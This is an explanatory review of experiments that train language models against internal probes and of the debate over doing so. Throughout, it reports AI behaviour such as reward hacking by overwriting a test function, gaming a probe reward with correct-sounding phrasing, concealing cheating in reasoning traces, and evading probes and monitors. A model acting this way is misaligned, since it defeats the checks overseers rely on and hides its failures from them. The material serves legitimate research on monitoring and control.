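Wehner and Fritz's experiment on toxic language instead tests whether probes still work after they have labelled the training data. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google without alignment training, and had it reply to toxic comments from an online forum. In one run, a single probe chose the DPO pairs from replies the model had written to 10,000 comments before DPO. In a second, Wehner and Fritz averaged the predictions of ten probes, each fitted on a different set of 500 replies. In a third, a separate text classifier chose the pairs.

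They then used the same text classifier to identify toxic replies to 100 new comments. Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic.

| Source of the labels | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes used for labelling kept an AUROC of 0.977 in the one-probe run and 0.987 in the ten-probe run. Training on probe labels therefore reduced toxicity and left the probes usable, whereas detection was worst after training on the text classifier's labels, which involved no probe. Wehner and Fritz call this a surprising reversal.

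The samples are too small to support much confidence. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. The difference between 11% and 14% is three replies out of 100. If the AUROCs also come from 100 replies each, the 0.770 is based on about 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of almost 0.09. The classifier run would then differ from the one-probe run by about 1.6 standard errors and from the ten-probe run by about 2.5. Neither figure includes variation between seeds.

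Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe labels gives the model an incentive to preserve the features the probe detects, because the model must tell preferred replies from rejected ones and the probe's scores determine those labels. They say a text classifier provides no such incentive because the model has no access to the representations the classifier uses.

As stated, this doesn't fit how DPO works. The model has no access to the probe's scores either. The probe scored replies the model wrote before training, and the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of those texts. If the probe and the classifier had chosen the same pairs, the two runs would have been identical. The loss also doesn't preserve the encoding that the probe detects, since a rotation like the one in the LessWrong debate would leave the loss unchanged.

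A weaker version of the explanation is possible. Pairs chosen by a probe differ along a direction that the model already represents clearly. The easiest way for DPO to learn the preference may be to reuse that direction, which would keep it intact or even strengthen it. Pairs chosen by an outside classifier might differ in ways that the model represents less clearly, so training on them could change more of the encoding.

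However, the lower AUROC in the classifier run could also come from a change in the text. The classifier selected the training pairs and also labelled the test replies as toxic or clean. Training on its labels might have removed the most blatantly toxic replies and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to rank. Suppose that before training there were 13 blatant and 10 borderline toxic replies, and that a probe ranked a blatant one above a clean reply 99% of the time and a borderline one 75% of the time. The AUROC would be 0.89. If training removed 12 of the blatant replies, it would fall to 0.77 even though the model encoded toxicity exactly as before.

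The retrained probes give some support to this reading. If training had only moved toxicity to a new direction in the activations, they should have outperformed the held-out probes, but in all three DPO runs they did slightly or clearly worse. This may be because toxicity had become harder to read from the activations, or because the remaining cases were more ambiguous and the retrained probes had fewer toxic examples to learn from.

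Running the same toxic and clean texts through all three trained models would help to separate these explanations, since only the activations could then differ. Wehner and Fritz also acknowledge that training might have removed the toxic processing, or might have left it in place and still detectable while making the replies non-toxic. Better probe measurements may not show which happened.

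## Experiments that train through the probe's gradient

When a probe's score is a term in the loss rather than only a source of labels, training can lower the score by changing the activations directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, tests whether such training changes behaviour or only hides it from the probe. The probes supplied the only signal for better behaviour, with no example refusals to imitate and no preference labels. To reduce harmfulness, the researchers trained two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer tended to refuse. To improve honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

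### The loss

At each step the current model wrote replies to 16 prompts, half of them harmful requests (or prompts that induce lying) and half harmless. The researchers scored the tokens of these replies with the probes and then adjusted a small set of add-on weights to reduce

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t))

Here T is the number of tokens, h_t the activations at token *t*, and z_k the score from the *k*-th probe, which is positive if the probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest.

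Suppose one probe gives three tokens scores of 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Their penalties are 3, 1.5 and 0, so L_probe is 1.5. Training pushes the first two scores down equally hard, because the penalty has a slope of 1 wherever it is above zero. It doesn't push the third score down, because that token's penalty is already zero. The 1 in the formula is a margin. Without it, training would stop pushing a token's score down as soon as it reached the boundary, where a small change could make the probe flag the token again.

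The sum over *k* allows for several probes at once. The researchers compared a single probe with sets of probes, usually 16, on the same layer. A set flags a token if any of its probes does, so the activations avoid a penalty only if none of the probes flags them. Some probes were linear and others non-linear. A non-linear probe first transforms the activations, which lets it draw a curved boundary. The harmfulness probes read only layer 19, and the dishonesty probes read layers 20 to 35.

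L_KL preserves the model's ordinary behaviour by comparing the original and trained models' next-token probabilities on a fixed pool of answers to benign instructions. It grows when the trained model gives a low probability to tokens that the original gave a high probability. Unlike the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, it covers only the benign pool, so it does not directly penalise changes in the model's replies to harmful requests. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

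Although the model writes new replies at every step, this is not policy-gradient reinforcement learning. No reply gets a reward or an advantage, and the loss never compares one reply with another. For a single probe, the gradient of the penalty is

∇L_probe = (1/T) · Σ ∇z(h_t), summed over tokens with z(h_t) > −1

This is the activation term alone, with no text term to favour some replies over others. The model's later replies can still change, because the layers above the probe use the altered activations to predict the next word.

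### Frozen and continuously updated probes

With frozen probes, L_probe fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of how harmful an answer is, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe.

In the runs with continuously updated probes, the researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled replies, half harmful and half benign, through the current model after each step and trained the probes further on the new activations. Harmfulness fell sharply in these runs. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests not used for training or checkpoint selection. It also includes results for DPO on 750 preference pairs from the same source as the labelled replies.

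| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The researchers found that in the runs with a frozen probe, the activations for harmful and benign text both moved towards lower probe scores until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. Suppose harmful replies score 1 and benign ones −2. A shift of −2 takes them to −1 and −4, which brings the penalty to zero without changing any reply. If the probe is then refit, its constant rises by about 2, the harmful replies score about 1 again and the penalty returns.

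Refitting therefore cancels any shift that affects the labelled replies and the model's own replies alike. The penalty falls permanently only if the model's replies come to differ from the labelled harmful ones, either by being less harmful or by being harmful in a way that the labelled examples don't cover. Refitting doesn't prevent the second, because the 1,500 labelled replies stay the same throughout. We know from the StrongREJECT scores that the replies mostly became less harmful.

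Refitting the probes mattered more than their design. On Mistral, sets of between 1 and 64 probes gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. Probes discarded and fitted from scratch at every step did about as well as updated ones, with scores between 0.05 and 0.22 on the same 40 requests. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reran the method on a different set of requests and also found that refitting worked better. Harmfulness stalled at 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe, but fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates with a refitted one.

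The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark whose score is the share of answers given under pressure that don't contradict the model's stated belief. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The average score on three tests of general ability (knowledge, mathematics and following instructions) stayed within 5% of its original value.

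These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the most honest of up to 30 versions of each model using the same 100 test questions, and with so few questions each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The gains also varied by type of question. On requests to write disinformation, the single probe raised honesty from 0.17 to 0.50, while the set of non-linear probes raised it to only 0.33. On questions about statistics, the set raised honesty from 0.60 to 0.90 and the single probe had no effect. The researchers kept updating the probes in all the honesty runs, so the evidence that frozen probes fail comes from the harmfulness runs. MASK judges the final answer, so the scores don't show how the training affected Qwen's reasoning trace.

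### A frozen probe in supervised fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz also trained through a frozen probe, but on text the model had not written. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments from an online forum, as a developer might when a dataset mixes useful information with abuse. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss, the share rose to 35%, whether they used one probe or ten in turn.

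A difference of three replies in 100 is less than half its standard error, so it may be due to chance. A stronger penalty did not clearly help. In a separate comparison, Wehner and Fritz used ten probes and penalty weights from 1 to 1,000. After training, toxicity was 40% without a penalty and between 32% and 42% with one, depending on the weight and on how they combined the probes.

One likely reason is that the two parts of the loss conflicted. The main part rewarded the model for predicting the next word of a toxic comment, while the probe term penalised its activations as it did so. The model could satisfy both by encoding toxicity differently and still predicting the same words. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study, by contrast, no part of the loss rewarded harmful text.

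The form of the penalty may also have mattered. Wehner and Fritz penalised the probe's estimated probability *p*, whose slope with respect to the raw score is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.02 when *p* is 0.98, so the gradient is weakest on the text that the probe most confidently classifies as toxic. A larger penalty weight should compensate for this, but weights of up to 1,000 had little effect, so the conflict with the main loss seems the better explanation.

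The probes themselves held up fairly well, as these AUROCs show.

| Fine-tuning | Original probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe term | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe in the loss | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes in the loss | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning lowered the scores of toxic and clean text together and kept their order, so that a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. This would explain why the AUROCs stayed high, since AUROC depends only on the order. The original probes' small AUROC losses, of 0.016 and 0.032, must come from changes in the order, but those changes could be noise, because an AUROC near 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.02 if it comes from 100 replies.

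### What a refitted probe proves

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models with updated probes, then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 for probes fitted the same way to the original models. The trained models therefore still encode both properties in a form that a linear probe can read, and anyone with labelled examples can build a new monitor about as good as the old one.

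If a new probe works after training, that shows only that some direction separates the two classes. A probe fitted before training could still fail, because the new probe has its own direction and threshold. The probes that the researchers kept updating rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. This suggests that the encoding moved, but the angle alone is weak evidence because probes with different directions can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes, all fitted to one unchanged model, had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, or about 76 degrees.

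The direct test is to run the original probe on the trained model. When Fel and colleagues did this for harmfulness, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. It fell whether or not they had refitted the probe used in training, so refitting improved the model's behaviour but did not keep the original probe accurate. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30 after 400 updates, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones.

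If harmful and safe answers both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.60 would reduce the share of harmful answers a deployed monitor catches at a 1% false positive rate from about 23% to between 2% and 3%. Under the same assumption, even a successfully refitted harmfulness probe would miss most harmful answers at that false positive rate, as the original probe would have before training.

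The hinge penalty may explain this fall, because it pushes only on tokens that score above −1 and so acts mostly on harmful text. If harmful replies move from 1 to −1 and benign ones stay at −2, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1 and the two groups overlap more. A uniform shift can't explain the fall, because it would leave the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The frozen runs at ETH Zurich and Tübingen showed both groups moving down together, but a shared shift and a shrinking gap could easily occur in the same run.

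Fel and colleagues also tested whether the gradient through the probe was responsible. They started with a training method whose gradient reaches the model only through the probabilities of its words, then added the hinge penalty from a fixed probe on the model's own activations. Adding the penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop occurred in both models.

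Moving the old monitor to a different layer would not have helped much. The penalty acted on layer 19, but probes that Fel and colleagues had fitted to the original model lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. The gradient passes back through all the layers below the probe, so training can change the encoding in many of them at once.

A refitted probe also can't show that the model now behaves well. In the September study, new probes did just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, although those models were still harmful. The main harmfulness test also used labelled replies from an existing dataset, so it measured how the trained model encodes text it reads, whereas a monitor in use would have to detect harm in text the model writes.

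Refitting needs correct labels too. Harmful text is easy to label because a reader can recognise it. Lies are harder to label, and a probe fitted to one kind of lie may not detect another. The AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty come from a dataset in which models were instructed to deceive. On MASK, where the honesty gains appeared, the new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72. The figure for the original model was 0.73, so training did little damage to detection there. But the probes were never good at detecting the kind of lie that training reduced.

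Even if a refitted linear probe had failed, the activations could still have encoded the property. Suppose two harmful texts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two safe ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every safe one. A non-linear probe can learn this difference, and a later layer of the model can use it.

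Fel and colleagues got a small artificial network to encode an unwanted feature non-linearly by repeatedly locating the feature's direction and deleting it. When they deleted it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the feature, while a non-linear probe recovered it almost perfectly. The network still used the feature, reaching an accuracy of 0.80 compared with the 0.65 possible without it. When they waited 20 steps or more between deletions, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding. Deleting a direction is a harsher intervention than a probe penalty, but the result is a reason to be careful about refitting a probe very often.

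They found little sign of such an encoding in the language models trained against harmfulness probes. Non-linear probes outperformed new linear ones by 0.02 to 0.04, about the same margin as in models trained without a harm penalty.

### Whether less harmful means aligned

The models that became less harmful almost never learned to refuse. In the versions that the researchers selected from the runs with updated probes, at most 1% of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. The rest of the improvement came from three other kinds of reply:

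- **Redirection:** the model answered a harmless question in place of the one it was asked. One model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish".
- **Pseudo-compliance:** the model appeared to comply but left out anything usable, for instance by writing a program with a placeholder where the harmful code would go.
- **Disrupted text:** the reply broke down. Asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, one model wrote a list of numbers with nothing beside them. Such text made up a large share of the replies, especially on Mistral.

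These models became much better at not helping people do harm, but a developer normally also wants the model to recognise a harmful request and refuse it openly. Pseudo-compliance falls far short of this, since the user receives a fake version of what they asked for. Disrupted text suggests that training made harmful replies hard to write without teaching the model what to write instead. The loss has no term for a good response, and the researchers acknowledge that a probe objective doesn't specify one.

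Studies also report different effects on harmless requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and found that the trained models refused at most 6% of them. When Fel and colleagues reran the method with updated probes, the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts from the same benchmark after 50 updates. The two results may be compatible. The first study tested versions chosen for keeping their general ability. It also counted refusals, whereas Fel and colleagues counted answers, and a model that writes broken text does neither.

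The number of updates also matters. Among versions that answered at least 80% of the safe prompts and kept 95% of their general ability, the lowest harmfulness scores Fel and colleagues got with this method were 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, compared with about 0.70 before training. After 1,000 updates, the models' replies to harmful requests had become gibberish.

The honesty runs are better evidence of alignment. The researchers found that Qwen's replies stayed coherent and relevant, and that the model became more honest by challenging false premises or admitting what it had concealed. Before training, it agreed to write an article "proving" that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, and invented whistleblowers for it. After training, it told the user that the evidence for the dinosaur was overwhelming. The new reply still contained mistakes, such as giving 2000 as the date of a skeleton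 found in 1988, but MASK is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

The difference between the two sets of runs may come from their starting points. Qwen had its normal training intact and could already answer honestly when not under pressure, so the probes only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The Mistral and Llama models rarely or never refused, so the probes had little or nothing to strengthen. This is a guess, because the runs also differed in model, layers and data. Training an ordinary model that already refuses some harmful requests would test this by showing whether refusals become more common.

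The gains in harmlessness were also easily undone. When the researchers fine-tuned four of their probe-trained Llama models on ordinary, harmless conversations, all four became harmful again. One model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of the conventionally safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning may override the small set of weights added by probe training, though they haven't tested this. They ran the experiment only on the harmfulness models, so we don't know whether Qwen's honesty would last longer.

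## Experiments in which probe scores are the reward

A probe's score can also be the reward, or part of it, with no gradient passing through the probe. Three projects have tried this on different tasks. One model learned to retract its own false claims, and a second never started cheating on programming problems. A third got much worse at arithmetic while its probe scores rose to nearly perfect.

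### A reward for correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to state fewer falsehoods. Checking facts by web search is slow and expensive, so they trained probes to imitate a fact-checker. Gemma first gave four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and looked them up. It found evidence for 65% of them, classified 23% as unsupported and couldn't settle the rest.

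Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a long answer to a question.
2. One probe marks the words that make up each factual claim, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. Claims with an estimate of 0.7 or more can go on to the next step.
3. In a separate conversation, a prompt tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim. The model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short continuation that does so. It makes 32 attempts for each claim.
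4. A third probe grades the corrections and a fourth the retractions. Each estimates the chance that the attempt has dealt with the error properly.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

All four probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and read the original model's activations during training. The two that graded attempts had been trained on about 490,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions that Gemini had already marked.

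The reward depended on both the probe's score and a copy of the original model that read each attempt. Vague attempts earned nothing, and unreadable ones lost reward. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so Prasad and colleagues scaled the reward for retractions down to 65% and adjusted it during training to keep about three corrections for every two retractions.

The model received no reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one. Before training, it maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, but afterwards it maintained almost none. This did little harm, because the probes wrongly flagged only about one claim per answer, but the model had learned to back down whenever it was challenged.

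### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) with the trained model and the probes working together. When the probes flag a claim, the model makes 32 attempts to correct or retract it, and a probe helps to choose one. The chosen attempt goes straight into the answer, and the model continues from there. The table averages the paper's counts over three training runs.

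| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After deducting the claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points come from how a correction affects the text after it. A model that has just corrected itself is less likely to build on the mistake, and it may also become more careful. It makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but that drop is too small to explain most of the effect. The last 13 points are a net figure, because the model properly corrected or retracted about 3.1 false claims per answer but also withdrew 0.9 true ones.

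Much of the reduction doesn't require training. With the same probes and corrections placed in the text, the original model achieves a reduction of about 31%, and Prasad and colleagues attribute 25 points of this to the corrections' effect on later text. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 27 points, including one or two from choosing among 32 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions reached a 39% reduction in a single run.

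The clearest evidence that the probe reward worked is that, with a single attempt at each flagged claim, the model dealt properly with 17% of the false ones before training and 52% afterwards. Gemini judged these attempts using web search, so the improvement isn't just a rise in probe scores. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent error in its judgments would affect both the reward and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

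The trained model did about as well as the original on ten standard tests, with the largest loss being two points on a test of general knowledge. However, the corrections disrupted about 3% of answers. When asked about a US Supreme Court case, for example, the model began with a sound correction, later claimed never to have heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

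All seven authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that probes are useful in training. The paper publishes its counts for every run, so readers can recompute the 10, 35 and 13 points.

### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues ran the two monitoring probes on the trained model's own activations. In answers without inserted corrections, 88% of the claims that the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 61% of all false claims, almost the same as the 62% they caught before training. In answers with inserted corrections, the share of false claims caught fell from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the corrections had prevented the more obvious errors.

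These two probes only selected claims for the model to reconsider and never graded its attempts, so training put little pressure on them. The two grading probes are a better test. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model make 32 attempts at each flagged claim and used a grading probe to help choose the best. The probe read either the original model's activations or the trained model's, and the chosen attempts succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. But a single attempt succeeded 52% of the time, so even a useless probe would have lowered the success rate by only about three points. The result is consistent with the probe still working after training, but a drop that small would have been hard to detect.

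Goodfire's post about the paper concludes that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support this comparison, because training didn't reward the model for changing its representations. The paper states more cautiously that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and that further optimisation might change this.

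### A penalty for cheating on programming problems

In reward hacking, a model gets its reward without doing the task. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark posted on the Alignment Forum, compares ways of preventing it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning trace switched off, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the original and could be written to pass any code.

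A solution that passed earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its solutions, and it solved about 20% of the training problems honestly. With no intervention, the model found the loophole in every run, typically within 80 to 100 updates. After training, these models cheated on about 79% of the test problems.

The researchers fitted a linear probe on layer 34 to detect cheating. It had an AUROC of 0.99, and they set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. In the penalty runs, a solution flagged by the probe lost 3 points. In the screening runs, they left flagged solutions out of the update, so these were neither rewarded nor punished. They used a full set of hidden tests, independent of the probe, to determine which solutions were actually cheats.

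With the penalty, none of the three runs learned to cheat, and each produced at most three cheating solutions out of about 51,000. Three runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate, and the 95% upper limit on that rate is 63%. With screening, one run in three learned to cheat.

During the penalty runs, the probe classified only about 80% of solutions correctly. Almost none of the solutions were cheats, so nearly all of its mistakes must have been false alarms. It flagged about 20% of honest solutions, far more than the intended 5%. We can therefore infer little from the 80% about how many cheats the probe would catch, and three cheats per run are too few to measure that.

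The researchers also built a monitor from the hidden tests and flipped 10% of its verdicts, which made it 90% accurate. The model still learned to cheat in one of the three runs that used this monitor for the penalty. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe did better because it may detect precursors of cheating. A simpler explanation is that the flipped monitor missed one cheat in ten, and each missed cheat earned the full reward, whereas the probe's mistakes were mostly penalties on honest work.

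Results with a language model as the judge fit this explanation. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught between 85% and 95% of cheats, and it still gave some protection when used as a penalty. Across the penalty runs, models trained with less accurate monitors were worse at programming, probably because false alarms reduced their reward for sound code.

The possible signs of evasion came from screening runs. In one run with the language-model judge, the solutions grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long solutions. In the probe-screened run where the model learned to cheat, the probe's accuracy fell, and screening eventually removed more than half of each batch. The few cheats that got through then dominated the updates. Claude Opus 4.5 compared solutions for the researchers and found that later ones, and those the probe missed, had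 more comments, including explanations that didn't match the code. One sentence in the post attributes this to a probe penalty, but the detailed account describes a screening run.

Nobody tested whether the comments themselves lowered the probe's score, so this is weak evidence of evasion. A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), makes evasion more credible. It reports that models can learn to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in both probes and language-model judges. It also reports that monitors leaking more learning signal suppress reward hacking better, but models evade them more often.

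Wong and colleagues used these lessons to design monitors for two other tasks: medical conversations in which flattery earned reward, and biographies in which invented facts did. In the ICML conference abstract, they report that the improved monitors reduced reward hacking from 70–100% to zero, but in another version of the abstract they claim only that some of the interventions reduced it to its level before training.

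### A probe as the whole reward

In a project for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model using a probe's estimate of success as the only reward. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They fitted a linear probe to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to predict at the end of the reasoning trace whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.98. They then trained the model against the probe for 100 updates. A program also checked the arithmetic, but its results did not affect training.

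When training started from a model that was already good at the puzzle, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the score from the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32, the 25-point loss that the project reports. The loss was somewhat larger on separate test puzzles, where the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which started from a weaker model, accuracy fell from 29% to 7%.

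In the run that started from the stronger model, the probe's score and the program's score stayed close for the first 30 updates and then diverged. A developer who checked the model at update 20 would have seen no problem. The run that started from the weaker model went wrong almost immediately, perhaps because the probe was trained on the stronger model's texts.

The second run shows most clearly how the model earned its high scores. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it announced a step-by-step analysis and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. In the texts used to fit the probe, correct answers tended to come with phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such features. Before training against the probe, 15% of the stronger model's texts had at least three of them, and their number was moderately correlated with correctness. Afterwards,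 all of the second run's texts had at least three, and the correlation had almost vanished. This is text-level evasion, although the probe was meant to reward correctness, not to detect misconduct.

They also claim that training made the probe's direction causal. When they pushed the first run's activations along it, accuracy was 8 points higher than when they pushed in a random direction. But with about 97 examples per condition, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and a stronger push had the opposite effect, so the claim needs a larger test.

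The project also proposes a safe use for the probe, as a baseline. The checking program supplies the reward, and the average probe score of the other texts in the group is subtracted from it. Such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the design is safe in theory, but Yeung and Ramaswamy never ran the experiment. The design is also limited, because the probe can reduce noise in the updates but can't teach the model which answers are better.

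Two hybrid runs combined the probe with a program that checked answers. In one, the reward was the program's score multiplied by the probe's. The program gave wrong answers at most 0.1, which capped their reward at 0.1 regardless of the probe's score. In the other, the probe selected the four most promising of eight attempts, and the program graded those. Both runs avoided the collapse and ended with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training, though the gains were not significant under the stricter of two analyses. Both designs depend on an exact check of the answer, which a probe reward is usually meant to replace.

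The project deserves less weight than the other two because it is coursework that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its training runs used one tiny model, one puzzle and a single run per design. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that an accurate probe makes a safe reward. The loss of accuracy is too large to come from measurement noise, both starting points led to the same kind of failure, and the change in the texts explains the failure well.

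### Whether easy honest answers explain the difference

The results may differ because training against a probe works when the model can easily find an honest answer that earns a good reward. If it can't, evasion may be the only way to increase its reward.

*Features as Rewards* fits this explanation well. A model that doesn't know the right fact can always retract the claim, and Gemma quickly learned to do so. After 60 updates it properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13% before training. Its reward then shifted towards corrections, which require knowing the right answer and improved much more slowly. By the end of training it corrected 16.5% of the claims and retracted 35.7%.

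The programming benchmark lets us state the condition more exactly. Suppose the model can solve a given problem with probability *p* if it tries honestly, and the monitor misses a cheat with probability *m*. Leaving false alarms aside, the average rewards are

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p

cheating attempt: 0.5 + 3m

so honesty pays better only if *p* is greater than *m*. At the start *p* averaged about 20%, which means that a monitor had to catch more than 80% of cheats. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, *p* is zero and even a rare miss makes cheating the better choice. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so these are the problems on which the model is most likely to learn to cheat. This would explain why Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems can reduce reward hacking, which is the most direct evidence for the explanation so far.

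A stronger penalty can make up for a lack of honest successes. If a flagged cheat loses 4 points instead of 3, and the monitor misses a fraction m of cheats, a cheating attempt earns −0.5 + 4m on average. An honest failure earns 0.5, which is more as long as the monitor misses fewer than a quarter of cheats. The model then has a reason to stay honest even on problems it can't solve, although each false alarm also loses more points. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) likewise found that training against a deception probe can lead to honesty or to concealment, depending on how strong the penalties are.

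The Countdown project doesn't fit this pattern, because its stronger model could already solve more than half of the puzzles and still stopped giving honest answers. A wrong answer in the right style scored just as well and required no arithmetic. Truthful replies were also available for every question in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, but undetected lies received more reward. For training to favour honesty, an honest answer must therefore be easy to find and must also score higher than the best dishonest answer the model can find. The second condition depends on which dishonest answers the probe misses and on what else is in the reward. The most extreme experiments reward evasion itself. Gupta and Jenner (2025), cited in *Steering RL Training*, found that models trained this way learned to evade some kinds of detector but not others.

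The initial rate of misbehaviour may also matter. Qwen3-4B hardly ever cheated before training, so the penalty only had to stop a rare behaviour from spreading. Removing an established habit could be harder, because the model would try many more variants of it and be more likely to find one the probe misses.

The results can't be attributed to availability alone, because the projects differ in too many other ways. Prasad and colleagues used a model 24 times the size of the Countdown model, a KL penalty 20 times as strong, probes fitted to far more examples, and a second check on the quality of the text. Researchers could test the effect of availability by repeating the Prasad experiment without rewarding retractions. The model would then have to supply the right fact to earn any reward, which it initially did for only about 4% of the false claims that the probes caught. If it began to write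 confident corrections that passed the probe but failed Gemini's check, this would be good evidence that the easy honest option had been preventing evasion.

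## The argument over training on model internals

Training on probes has made some models more honest and taught others to evade the probe. People who accept these results still disagree about whether developers should train on a model's internals. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can still use a probe to check a finished model after training the model against it.

### The case for a ban

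Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025) gave the ban its popular name. A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers use a technique T to analyse M. Mowshowitz wrote that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. The rule covers reasoning traces as well as activations.

Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's experiment with penalties on "bad thoughts", and the order of events in that experiment is a better argument than the slogan. Early in training, adding the trace monitor to the reward clearly helped, because the model became more capable and cheated no more than the baseline. Later it learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept cheating. Mowshowitz thinks this happens because fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than behaving well, so the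 model learns it later. If he is right, a short test run will tend to make a detector look safer to train on than it is.

OpenAI's researchers knew what had happened because they could measure cheating without relying on the trace. They warned that without such a measure, nobody could tell that the model was misaligned. Developers also need the detector most in those cases. If a model has a hidden goal that it hasn't yet acted on, its behaviour looks the same whether the penalty removed the goal or concealed it.

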